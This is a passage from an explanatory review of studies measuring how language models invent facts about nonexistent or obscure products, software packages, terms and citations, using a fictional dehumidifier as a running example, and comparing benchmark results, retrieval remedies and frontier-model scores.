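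The proposed scoring is also limited to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a chatbot wrote, "Most dehumidifiers have a sensor on the coil, so the Torvik probably does too." If the Torvik has a sensor, a grader might mark this right and give it the same score as the flat assertion, so the model would gain nothing by adding "probably". Kalai and colleagues say that adapting benchmarks to such wording would be desirable. They also note that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary use.

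### Whether a model has to make things up

Some researchers hold that no grading scheme could solve the problem because hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Mohsin and colleagues give several proofs. In one, they number all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

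The argument is valid, but it has little to do with questions about dehumidifiers. It defines the truth specifically so that each model gets it wrong, and it counts every output as an answer that must match the truth. Another of their proofs, about questions that no program can always answer correctly, also requires the model to answer yes or no every time.

Their argument from limited capacity is more relevant. A finite model cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, so it will always lack details about some appliances, but it doesn't have to invent them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to any question it couldn't answer with them, and so never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point about language models, which can abstain when uncertain.

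Such a program would be little use to someone with an iced-up machine. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on this trade-off, in which a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output. These results concern what a model can assert, but a hedge changes the assertion. "Most dehumidifiers have a sensor on the coil, but I have no information about the Torvik" would be true even if the Torvik had no sensor, and the owner would still know where to look. A model that answered this way would be miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, since people who write about dehumidifiers rarely put it like that, but this would do the owner no harm.

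## Tests with products and terms that do not exist

Measuring how often a model makes up mechanisms is slow with real products, because someone has to find each manual and check every claim against it. Researchers can avoid this by asking about something they invented. The Torvik 300 is fictional, so any defrost delay a chatbot gives for it is made up, and a grader can mark the answer wrong without a manual. There is also no true answer that the model could have read during training.

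A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on such a test, so a fair test also needs questions about real things. The test shows whether a model detects that it lacks information, but it doesn't measure how good the model's inferences are. A claim that the Torvik has a sensor on its coil would count as an error, although the same inference would be right about many real machines.

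### Invented terms and events

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested 21 models with more than 60,000 terms and names that do not exist. Their program made new terms by replacing half of the words in real ones. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", blending "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make the new word. For events, places and creative works, it attached a rarer phrase to a common pattern, which produced names like "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen then discarded any name that appeared in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, papers and code with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

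Six models answered questions about the whole collection, and the others about smaller samples. The questions covered whether the thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. Abstaining included expressing doubt, asking for context, suggesting a typo, and openly guessing at the meaning from the parts of a name such as "entermolecule chemistry".

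On average, the six models treated the invented thing as real in 16.2% of replies when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The table gives several models' rates for invented terms. In model names, "8B" means 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
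| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning effort) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro affirmed the existence of only 2.8% of invented terms when asked directly, but it defined 35% of them when asked what they meant. It therefore did not affirm the existence of at least nine in ten of the terms it defined. For invented events, places and works, both rates were about 29%.

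Jung and Gonen also asked some models about the origin of a term's name, its applications and its relation to other concepts. They report that models had more trouble with these questions than with dates and places, and suggest that this is because more answers are plausible. PhantomBench comes closest to asking about mechanisms in its questions about applications, such as what problem the thing was designed to solve. The result fits the earlier point that a mechanism is easier to piece together than a date, since a model can use the words in "pericline circuit" to explain what one is for, but not to date it.

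This also makes the scoring less clear-cut than it looks. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor would probably take the phrase to mean skin inflammation caused by it. A model that gave this reading without a caveat would be counted as hallucinating. Some of the other definitions counted as errors are probably reasonable readings too, but that can't explain why GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 also supplied so many dates and places.

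Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of made-up definitions fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. Training on a specialist subject also had mixed effects. Google's medical model MedGemma made up answers about invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. The legal model SaulLM made up answers about invented legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

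Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly denied that an invented term existed, but they made up answers to the other questions more often than most of the ordinary models did. With higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS's rate of made-up answers about places fell from 73% to 44%. The 44% covers only the quarter of answers that it finished before reaching the length limit, so the drop may not reflect a real improvement.

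Even a reply that abstains can contain made-up facts. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 contained false information. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name. It then described a supposed 2017 incident in which a train derailment near Atlanta's airport grounded a Delta plane. A reader who saw the model admit ignorance might well trust the second statement more. A model that expresses uncertainty about a product as a whole therefore still needs to mark which individual claims are uncertain.

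### Software that does not exist

The questions in PhantomBench are about what things are, so they provide little evidence of what a model does when someone wants to use them. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a *package* (a bundle of reusable code), a setting or a language feature that does not exist. A third group included misspelled names of real packages and altered versions of familiar problems. Each request came with a note on why it was impossible, which the grader could consult. Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 solvable requests by slightly changing impossible ones, for instance by replacing an invented package with a real one.

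They gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they responded sensibly without refusing, such as by correcting a misspelled name. The models refused a solvable request only once in 1,547 attempts, so their refusals were hardly ever due to general caution.

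One request began "I'm on a deadline" and asked for help using dotenv-vault-lite to load environment variables from a file. Environment variables are settings, often including passwords, that a program reads from outside its own code. The request described dotenv-vault-lite as a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, but no such package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with a command to install it and a line of code to start it. The model also documented three options for advanced use: the file's path, its encoding, and a debug mode. It added a version for TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and ended with a security tip about keeping the settings file out of version control. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package were real.

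The model probably based the documentation on dotenv, a real package that does the same job and has options with the same three names. The example code even stores the invented package in a variable named "dotenv". The security tip is good advice for any package of this kind. As in the answer about the Torvik, the model states sound general knowledge and details borrowed from a similar product in the same confident tone. If someone did publish a package named dotenv-vault-lite, much of the description might turn out to be right.

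GPT-OSS 120B made a similar inference about "-Zsecure-runtime", an invented setting for the compiler of the programming language Rust. It said the setting was unstable and needed the experimental "nightly" version of the compiler, and it supplied a table of symptoms and fixes. Real settings that begin with "-Z" do need the nightly version, but the model applied this rule to a setting that does not exist.

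Dasu and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into four behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | Gives complete code with no caveat | 66% |
| Hedged compliance | Warns that the thing may not exist or the task may be impossible, then writes the code anyway | 19% |
| Task substitution | Quietly solves a different problem or drops a condition | 13% |
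| Degenerate output | Gives a skeleton, repeated text or no answer | 1.5% |

These shares are rough because a language model did the sorting, and its choices matched a human's for only 67% of the behaviours in a sample. Hedging made up 4% of the hallucinations of the two oldest models and 29% of those of the three models that hallucinated least. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to detect a suspect request and only later learn to refuse it.

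Counting hedged compliance as a failure makes sense for code, since a program that depends on a missing package won't run even if the answer includes a warning. A hedge would be more useful in an explanation of a dehumidifier, because the owner could still look for the sensor. PhantomBench's more lenient rule, which accepts an answer that expresses enough doubt, seems better for claims about how a product works.

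Hallucination fell much further with size on mathematically or logically impossible tasks than on nonexistent software:

| Model size | Impossible tasks | Nonexistent software | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason is that textbooks explain why certain tasks are impossible, and a larger model can learn this and apply it to new requests, whereas no text explains that dotenv-vault-lite does not exist. To infer that, a model would have to know the npm registry well enough to treat an unfamiliar name as evidence that the package does not exist. Because npm lists millions of packages, an unfamiliar name could easily belong to a real package that most models never learned about.

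The comparison by size is flawed because the models up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form and the larger ones did not. But the larger of the two GPT-OSS models was no better than the smaller one on nonexistent software (80% against 79%). The one clear exception was MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with a rate of 31%. It also used up its whole output allowance on 28 of the 361 requests without answering, and eight of those requests were solvable.

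### When the question assumes that the thing exists

The request for dotenv-vault-lite rests on the false assumption that the package exists, and models often go along with such assumptions. Dasu and colleagues found that the models made up code for 94% of requests that named a nonexistent npm package, but for only 14% of those that misspelled a real name. Unlike a misspelling, a well-formed name gives no sign in the request that anything is wrong.

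The phrasing of a request also seemed to matter. The hallucination rate was 64% when the user asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each task appeared in only one phrasing, so part of the difference could come from the tasks. The phrasings still ranked in the same order after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request.

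Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, made a more controlled comparison by presenting the same 300 false claims both alone and inside a routine work task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone and 10% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, which may account for much of the drop, but workplace prompts often contain such instructions. The models could evidently recognise these errors. With an invented product, they have no known fact to compare the claim with, so the problem may be worse.

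Telling a model to check for false assumptions can also make it reject true ones. In a small experiment in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of 120 false assumptions when given only the questions. When also told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of questions that had nothing wrong with them. In one case, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, was an antibiotic. A support chatbot that did this would tell many customers that real features did not exist, like the one that denied a feature its company had just released.

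Some small models make up answers much more often than others. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a small model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. Google's similarly small Gemma did so about 43 percentage points less often. The on-device model also rarely refused questions that did have answers, declining only 0.7% of 150.

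### Package names that models invent by themselves

The researchers supplied the invented name in the tests so far, but models also invent names themselves when a user asks for code. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 ordinary programming questions to each of five leading models from around the start of 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In a 2024 set of models given the same questions, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

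This kind of test does need an answer key, because nobody knows in advance which names a model will produce. Churilov first compared the names with old lists of packages and got rates of invented names of 4.6% to 6.1%. Checking the names against the live registries in November 2026 lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Many of the names counted as invented came from correct code, because a Python program can load a package under a different name from the one in the registry.

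The rates of 3.6–5.0% are far below the 94% for planted npm names, but they are averages over mostly easy cases, since most packages that come up in ordinary answers are popular ones that a model knows well. The 94% comes entirely from cases in which any use of the named package is an error. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, tried both approaches on the same older models and found nearly twice as much hallucination when they asked for a nonexistent package by name. They ran few trials with nonexistent names, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

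Models seem to invent these names by analogy, much as they invent mechanisms. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a nonexistent package, "@dbml/sql-to-dbml", for converting a database's structure into DBML, a language for describing databases, and gave a link to the package's page. Real packages use the "@dbml" prefix, and the rest of the name describes what such a tool would do. All five models invented the same 104 names, which Churilov attributes to shared training text and to models applying naming conventions too broadly. Attackers can exploit this by publishing malware under an invented name, as someone did with at least one name after Churilov's tests.

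### Whether the results apply to real, obscure products

Most of these results come from small or older models. The strongest model in PhantomBench was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Dasu and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Newer models can do much better, judging by BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that combine real terminology into nonsense. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, rejected 2%. For several model families, extended reasoning made the result worse. But the questions in BullshitBench are incoherent, which is itself evidence that something is wrong. A question about the Torvik is coherent, so a model could do well on BullshitBench and still describe the Torvik's defrost cycle.

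PhantomBench and the coding test also gave models no way to look things up. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often correctly declined to answer, probably because the search found nothing. Search helps less with a real but obscure product, because it may return a few shop listings and no manual.

Language models graded the answers, so some grades may be wrong. In PhantomBench, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models under test. Its grades agreed well with those of four human annotators on a sample of 120 replies. The judge that Dasu and colleagues used matched human labels on 94% of outcomes, so the headline rates for code are probably about right. Most of that judge's errors were on solvable requests where a model had used a real package but invented one of its functions. These cases are the most similar to making up how a real product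 works, which suggests that answers about real products will be harder to grade than answers about invented ones.

Two people rated a sample of invented names and real, obscure ones. They found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but they rated invented events, places and works as clearly less specific. Jung and Gonen argue that their test can still stand in for questions about rare subjects. Across eight models and several kinds of question, abstention on invented things had a correlation of 0.76 with abstention on rare real things, and only 0.32 with abstention on common ones. This is good evidence that a model that makes up answers about invented things will also tend to make up answers about rare ones. It does not show that the rates are equal, or how many of the answers about rare things were wrong.

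Declining to answer also does the user no harm when the product is invented, unlike when it is real. Some of the models that abstained most in PhantomBench, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also abstained more than others on common, real concepts. Developers who selected models only for their scores on invented names might end up with models that withhold useful inferences about real products.

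## Tests with real but obscure systems, with and without documentation

Software is the easiest kind of real product to test models on, because much of its documentation is public and a computer can check many of the answers.

### Rare and private software

An *API* (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a library or online service offers to programmers. A program *calls* a function by giving its name and supplying values, known as *arguments*. A call is a small mechanism claim, because it implies that the library or service has that function and that the function accepts those arguments.

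Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, wrote 622 short tasks that each need one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Each task gives the model the first lines of a program and a comment on what the next line should do, and the model writes the call. To grade the calls, the researchers made a dummy version of each function that accepts the same arguments as the real one. They also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a very large collection of public code. The table gives the share of valid calls.

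| Model | Over 100 appearances | 11–100 | 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |

GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems in a general programming test, so poor programming doesn't explain the 39%. These are old models, and current ones would probably do much better on the same functions.

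A company's private code is a closer match for the Torvik, since no public text describes it. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which four small models completed 200 pieces of code from a project at Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Half needed a function from a public library, and half needed one that existed only in the project. On average, the models got 12.75% of the public calls wrong and 85.25% of the in-house ones. The sample is small and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

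An example from a public Java project shows how these errors come about. The program has an object called "reaction", and the function that reports whether a character will react is "willReact". CodeLlama 7B wrote "getReact" instead. A human programmer might well have made the same guess, because Java functions that read a value usually begin with "get" and the function that changes this value is called "setReact".

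Even with the valid functions listed in the prompt, the four models got 44% of in-house calls wrong. The researchers therefore built software that prevents a model from writing any function name that the project doesn't contain. In a larger test on public Java projects, this cut the share of invented calls by 74% on average, compared with showing the model similar code. The same method can't be used for explanations, such as how a defrost cycle works, because there is no list of valid sentences.

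A valid call also shows only that the model used the right function name and arguments. The model might still be wrong about what the function does.

### Real sources with the wrong details

In *HALLUHARD*, a broader test, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite a source for each factual claim, then checked whether the source supported it. They wrote 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions.

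The judge is a program built around a language model. For the first three subjects, it splits the answer into atomic claims, searches the web for each cited source, and reads the full text, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For code, the whole reply counts as a hallucination if it contains a nonexistent package, a wrong installation command or a wrong function call. On about 120 claims that two people also checked, the judge's decisions matched theirs 97% of the time on whether a source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

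| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |

The rates for the first three subjects measure how far a reader can rely on the citations, which is a stricter standard than whether the claims are true. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't contain all of it or if the citation gives the wrong year. A 60% rate for Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of what it wrote was false. For code, one bad line is enough to fail a reply, so longer replies are more likely to fail.

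Models cited a real source and misstated its contents more often than they invented the source. The published breakdown exaggerates this, because the judge's rules also count a claim with a bad source as a failure of content. But subtracting the claims with a bad source from all the hallucinated ones leaves those where the source was real, and for questions about research papers, these are still the larger group:

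| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source real, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6% | 46% |

Web search removed most of the bad sources for both models. It halved Opus 4.5's unsupported claims but made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a link. They also noticed that Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so Opus 4.5 may have improved partly by choosing sources that were easier to read.

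A chatbot that made this kind of error about the Torvik would cite the real manual as the source for a ten-minute delay that the manual never mentions. An owner who clicked the link and saw the right manual would probably be reassured, and only someone who read the section on defrosting would find the mistake.

The same thing happens with code, where wrong function calls outnumbered wrong imports and installation commands. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that this is because many web pages mention a function or the title of a paper, but often only the full documentation explains exactly how the function behaves, and only the paper itself contains its finer points. They did not measure how often the names and details appear in training text. Another, simpler explanation is that a program usually imports a few packages and then makes dozens of calls, so there are many more chances to get a call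 wrong.

The cloud tasks provide somewhat better evidence for the hypothesis. StarCoder2 3B wrote a valid call in 42% of them with no help. This rose to 53% when Jain and colleagues added the correct function's name to the prompt, and to 87% when they added both the name and the list of arguments. The model evidently lacked the arguments much more often than the name. The equivalent for the dehumidifier would be a model that can correctly say the machine has an automatic defrost but not what triggers it.

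HalluHard also provides newer but rougher evidence of how a programming language's rarity affects errors in code. Far more public code exists in Python than in Elixir or Scala. GPT-5 without reasoning made an error in 29% of its Python replies, 62% of its Elixir replies and 63% of its Scala replies. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 30%, 35% and 34%, so the gap had nearly closed. But even Elixir has plenty of public code, so these results don't show how the newer models would do with a library that hardly anyone uses.

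Citations got worse in longer conversations. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, apparently because the model was building on its own earlier text. In coding, the error rate fell from turn to turn because the follow-up questions tended to narrow to a single function or bug. A conversation about a broken appliance could follow either pattern. Errors might become less frequent as the owner asked about smaller parts of the machine, but a chatbot that had invented a coil sensor in its first reply might well go on to explain how to test it.

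### Are invented things a fair substitute for rare ones?

PhantomBench, which presents the large test with invented terms, argues that invented things can stand in for rare ones because models that abstain on one tend to abstain on the other. A side experiment in HalluHard seems to be evidence against this.

Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some of them about real but little-known artworks and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. They asked the same kinds of questions about artworks and papers that do not exist. Models struggled more with the real, obscure items than with the invented ones, where they were more likely to abstain.

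Their explanation, again a hypothesis, is that the training text contains nothing consistent about an invented title but often contains a little about a niche one. This may be enough to make the niche title seem familiar without supplying the answer, and a guess then has some chance of being right.

The two findings can be reconciled because PhantomBench reports a correlation, which concerns which models abstain more and on what, while HalluHard compares how much models abstain overall. If every model abstained on half as many niche items as invented ones, the correlation would be perfect and HalluHard's gap would remain. The findings conflict only if someone uses the rate of made-up answers about invented things to estimate the rate for rare real things. HalluHard suggests that this estimate would be too low.

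The tests also differ in other ways that could affect the size of the gap:

| | PhantomBench | HalluHard's side experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Invented items | Mostly terms assembled from parts of real words, plus events, places and works | Mainly titles of artworks and papers |
| Questions | Whether the thing exists, what it means, when and where it originated | Mostly authors, dates, identifiers and similar details |
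| Models | Mostly small or older ones, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Newer ones, including GPT-5.2 |

Models might be more willing to answer PhantomBench's questions because the parts of an invented term can suggest a meaning, whereas a paper's title gives no clue to its identification number. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on niche items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning.

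Neither test includes questions about how a real, obscure thing works. To settle the question for products, researchers could choose real dehumidifiers that few people own, invent others with equally plausible names, and ask the same models how each one defrosts. They would check every claim about the real machines against the manuals. It would help to add a third group of real machines that appear in a few shop listings but have no manual online. To check claims about these, the researchers would need the printed manual or the machine itself. If HalluHard's explanation is right, models should be more likely to describe a defrost cycle for the machines in the shop listings than for the invented ones, even though they have no more information about how those machines defrost.

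An even cleaner test would be to train a small model on text that mentions different made-up products zero, one, ten or a hundred times, without ever describing how they work. Any increase in confident explanations at higher counts would then have to come from familiarity with the name.

### A power grid from memory

Few tests ask a model to describe the structure of a named system. One that does is *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026), a set of 200 questions about electrical power systems. Researchers in this field test their methods on standard model grids called IEEE test systems. Each grid is a network of *buses*, the points where power lines, generators and consumers connect. Asking which buses have a direct line between them is much like asking which parts of a machine are connected.

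Forty of the questions concern such connections. Thirty of them required knowledge of a standard grid, and GPT-5.4 got 63% of these right from memory. The other ten stated the connections, and it got 90% right. When the researchers supplied verified data on the grids, the scores rose to 97% and 100%, and the median response time fell from 10.4 seconds to 2.5.

These grids are not obscure, since their names appear in many papers. But most of those papers don't need to print the full list of connections, so the result fits the idea that models learn names better than details. It also suggests that a model can be familiar with a system's name and still describe the system inaccurately.

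The other questions are less relevant to made-up mechanisms. Many test calculation, such as finding the best place for a generator, and the overall score of 39% for ten models (73.5% for GPT-5.4) reflects many errors in arithmetic and reasoning. But one result is relevant to guessing, because the ten models handled only 41% of questions correctly when they lacked the information to answer and should have said so, compared with 78% when they had enough. None of the prompts encouraged them to abstain.

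Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed on 98%. But each model answered each question only once, and the 63% figure comes from 30 questions, so it could easily be off by 15 points or more.

### Letting the model look things up

The obvious remedy is to let the model look up the answer. The power-grid experiment is close to the best case for this, since the researchers supplied data that contained the answer. Lookups in ordinary use are less dependable, and their results vary widely.

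In HalluHard, web search cut GPT-5.2's error rate on coding from 32% to 16%. Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search. Each figure comes from 600 replies, so the increase could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that search helped Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two models. Opus 4.5 may have searched less, or searched for the wrong things. The questions might also have contributed. One asks for five Scala libraries that perform a certain function, and a model that found only three might make up the other two.

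Many systems use *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Jain and colleagues varied how often their program found the right page. When it did so half of the time, StarCoder2 3B's valid calls to common functions fell from 84% to 67%. The model could already call most of these functions correctly, and the wrong pages seem to have interfered. Retrieval reduced valid calls to common functions unless it found the right page more than 80% of the time. Even unreliable retrieval helped with rare functions, because the model had learned little about them that wrong pages could disrupt.

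Retrieving documentation only when the model seemed to need it gave better results. In one method, the model wrote a call and the program checked the function's name against a list of real ones. If the name was missing, the program fetched the documentation and the model tried again. Another method retrieved documentation when the model's confidence was low. Selective retrieval raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls by 8.2 percentage points. There is no such list of valid names for appliances, so a chatbot would need some other way to determine when to retrieve the manual.

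In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) had eight small open-weight models recommend packages for 4,000 programming tasks. When a retrieval program first searched the public registry and gave the models descriptions of real packages, the average share of invented names fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. The share fell by more than 20 percentage points for Ruby and Rust, but rose by 12.7 points for JavaScript, where seven of the eight models got worse. Gemma 1B's rate on JavaScript rose from 34% to 61%.

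It seems odd that showing a model real packages would lead it to name more false ones. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their JavaScript index or search setup. If so, the result would be weaker evidence against retrieval in general, but a company could easily make the same mistake with its own documents and not notice.

Documentation may not contain the answer to a user's question. For example, a manual may explain that a dehumidifier defrosts automatically but not mention the delay. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on this kind of gap. A program generated the documents by filling in templates from a database, so Roig knew exactly what they contained and did not need a language model to grade the answers. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about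 a detail that a particular document left out, so any specific answer was made up.

| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest rate of made-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.2% |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.2% |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.3% |

With the shortest documents, which were still longer than most appliance manuals, the median model made up about 25% of its answers to these questions, even at its best setting. Some models got much worse with longer documents. GLM 4.6 went from making up 7% of its answers at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000.

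A model that was good at finding facts could still invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about facts in a single document, but it made up answers to 53% of questions about facts that the document didn't contain. A company that tested its chatbot only on questions that the manual answers would therefore miss the problem. Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, but has released the models' raw answers for others to check. The study includes no closed models, so it doesn't show how well the leading commercial chatbots handle questions that a manual doesn't answer.

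People often ask for help because a system isn't working as its manual describes. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) describes a support assistant for users of Purdue University's supercomputers. A language model answers each question using passages retrieved from 849 pages of user guides, and a small model that Purdue trained on 11,244 past questions and the staff's replies to them gives a second answer. A language model then merges the two.

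The researchers tested the assistant on 400 real help requests that were not in its training data. Two other language models scored each answer's correctness from 1 to 5, using the staff's reply as the standard.

| Source of the answer | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| Small model with neither source | 2.87 |
| User guides | 2.78 |
| Small model trained on past requests | 3.20 |
| Both, merged | 2.66 |

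Documentation brought no visible benefit on these requests, partly because of how the researchers scored the answers. Staff had often solved the problem by changing someone's account or storage limit, which no user guide describes, so an accurate answer from the guides could get a low score. The two judges also disagreed about training on past requests. One scored the model trained this way well above the one using the guides (3.19 against 2.38), while the other scored them nearly the same (3.21 against 3.18). The assistant used fairly small models because the requests could not leave the university, and a stronger model might have made better use of the guides.

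Both judges gave the merged answers the lowest scores. For 30% of the questions, the merged answer scored at least half a point below the worse of the two answers it combined. Merging also makes it harder for users to see which statements come from the guides and which from a model's memory of old requests. Barezi and colleagues recommend showing the trained model's answer with the documentation's answer beside it, as a cited second opinion. This would label each whole answer with its source.

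Staff replies in the researchers' training data often reported what the staff had done, such as adding the user to a queue. A model trained on such replies would learn to say that it had done the same, even though it couldn't. The researchers had another model rewrite these replies as instructions for the user, and they deleted the ones that still claimed an action or reported a temporary fault.

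The support chatbot that denied its company's new feature existed made a mistake much like the ones in Roig's study. Looking something up can supply a missing fact, but when the documents don't contain the answer, the model still has to detect this and report it.

### Current frontier models

Most of these studies used models that are no longer the best available. For the newest models, the main evidence is about short factual questions. In a 2026 summary of its own assessment, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

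Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test launched in October 2026, measures recall of facts from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports the percentage of questions a model answers correctly and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

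Claude Fable 5.1 was right most often, on 68% of the questions. Its net score was 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% and declined or partly answered only about 10%. When it did not get the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly 70% of the time. Similarly, DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers.

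Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Leading models can evidently decline most of the questions they would get wrong, although these two answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 did.

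The choice between the two profiles depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Under the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1's results would be worth about 2 points per 100 questions and Carbon's about 45. (The models did not know of such a penalty, and might have answered differently if they had.)

The difference would probably be larger for obscure products, because a model lacks the answer more often. If each model knew only 20% of the facts about such products and kept the same hallucination rate on the rest, Fable 5.1 would give a wrong answer to about 55% of the questions, and Carbon to about 9%. But the hallucination rate may well change, since a model might become more cautious as a subject gets more obscure, or less cautious if HalluHard is right about niche items.

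AA-Omniscience rewards a model for declining to answer when it would have been wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model would offer a useful inference about a dehumidifier and make clear that it was an inference.

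## Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it infers

A chatbot can label its claims accurately only if something inside the model differs between recalling and inferring. For example, its internal activity when it infers a ten-minute defrost delay for the Torvik 300 would have to differ from its activity when it repeats a delay it learned from a manual. Researchers look for such differences by recording the numbers a model computes as it processes a question. They then change some of those numbers to see whether the answer changes, because a pattern can accompany an answer without influencing it.

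### Familiar and unfamiliar names

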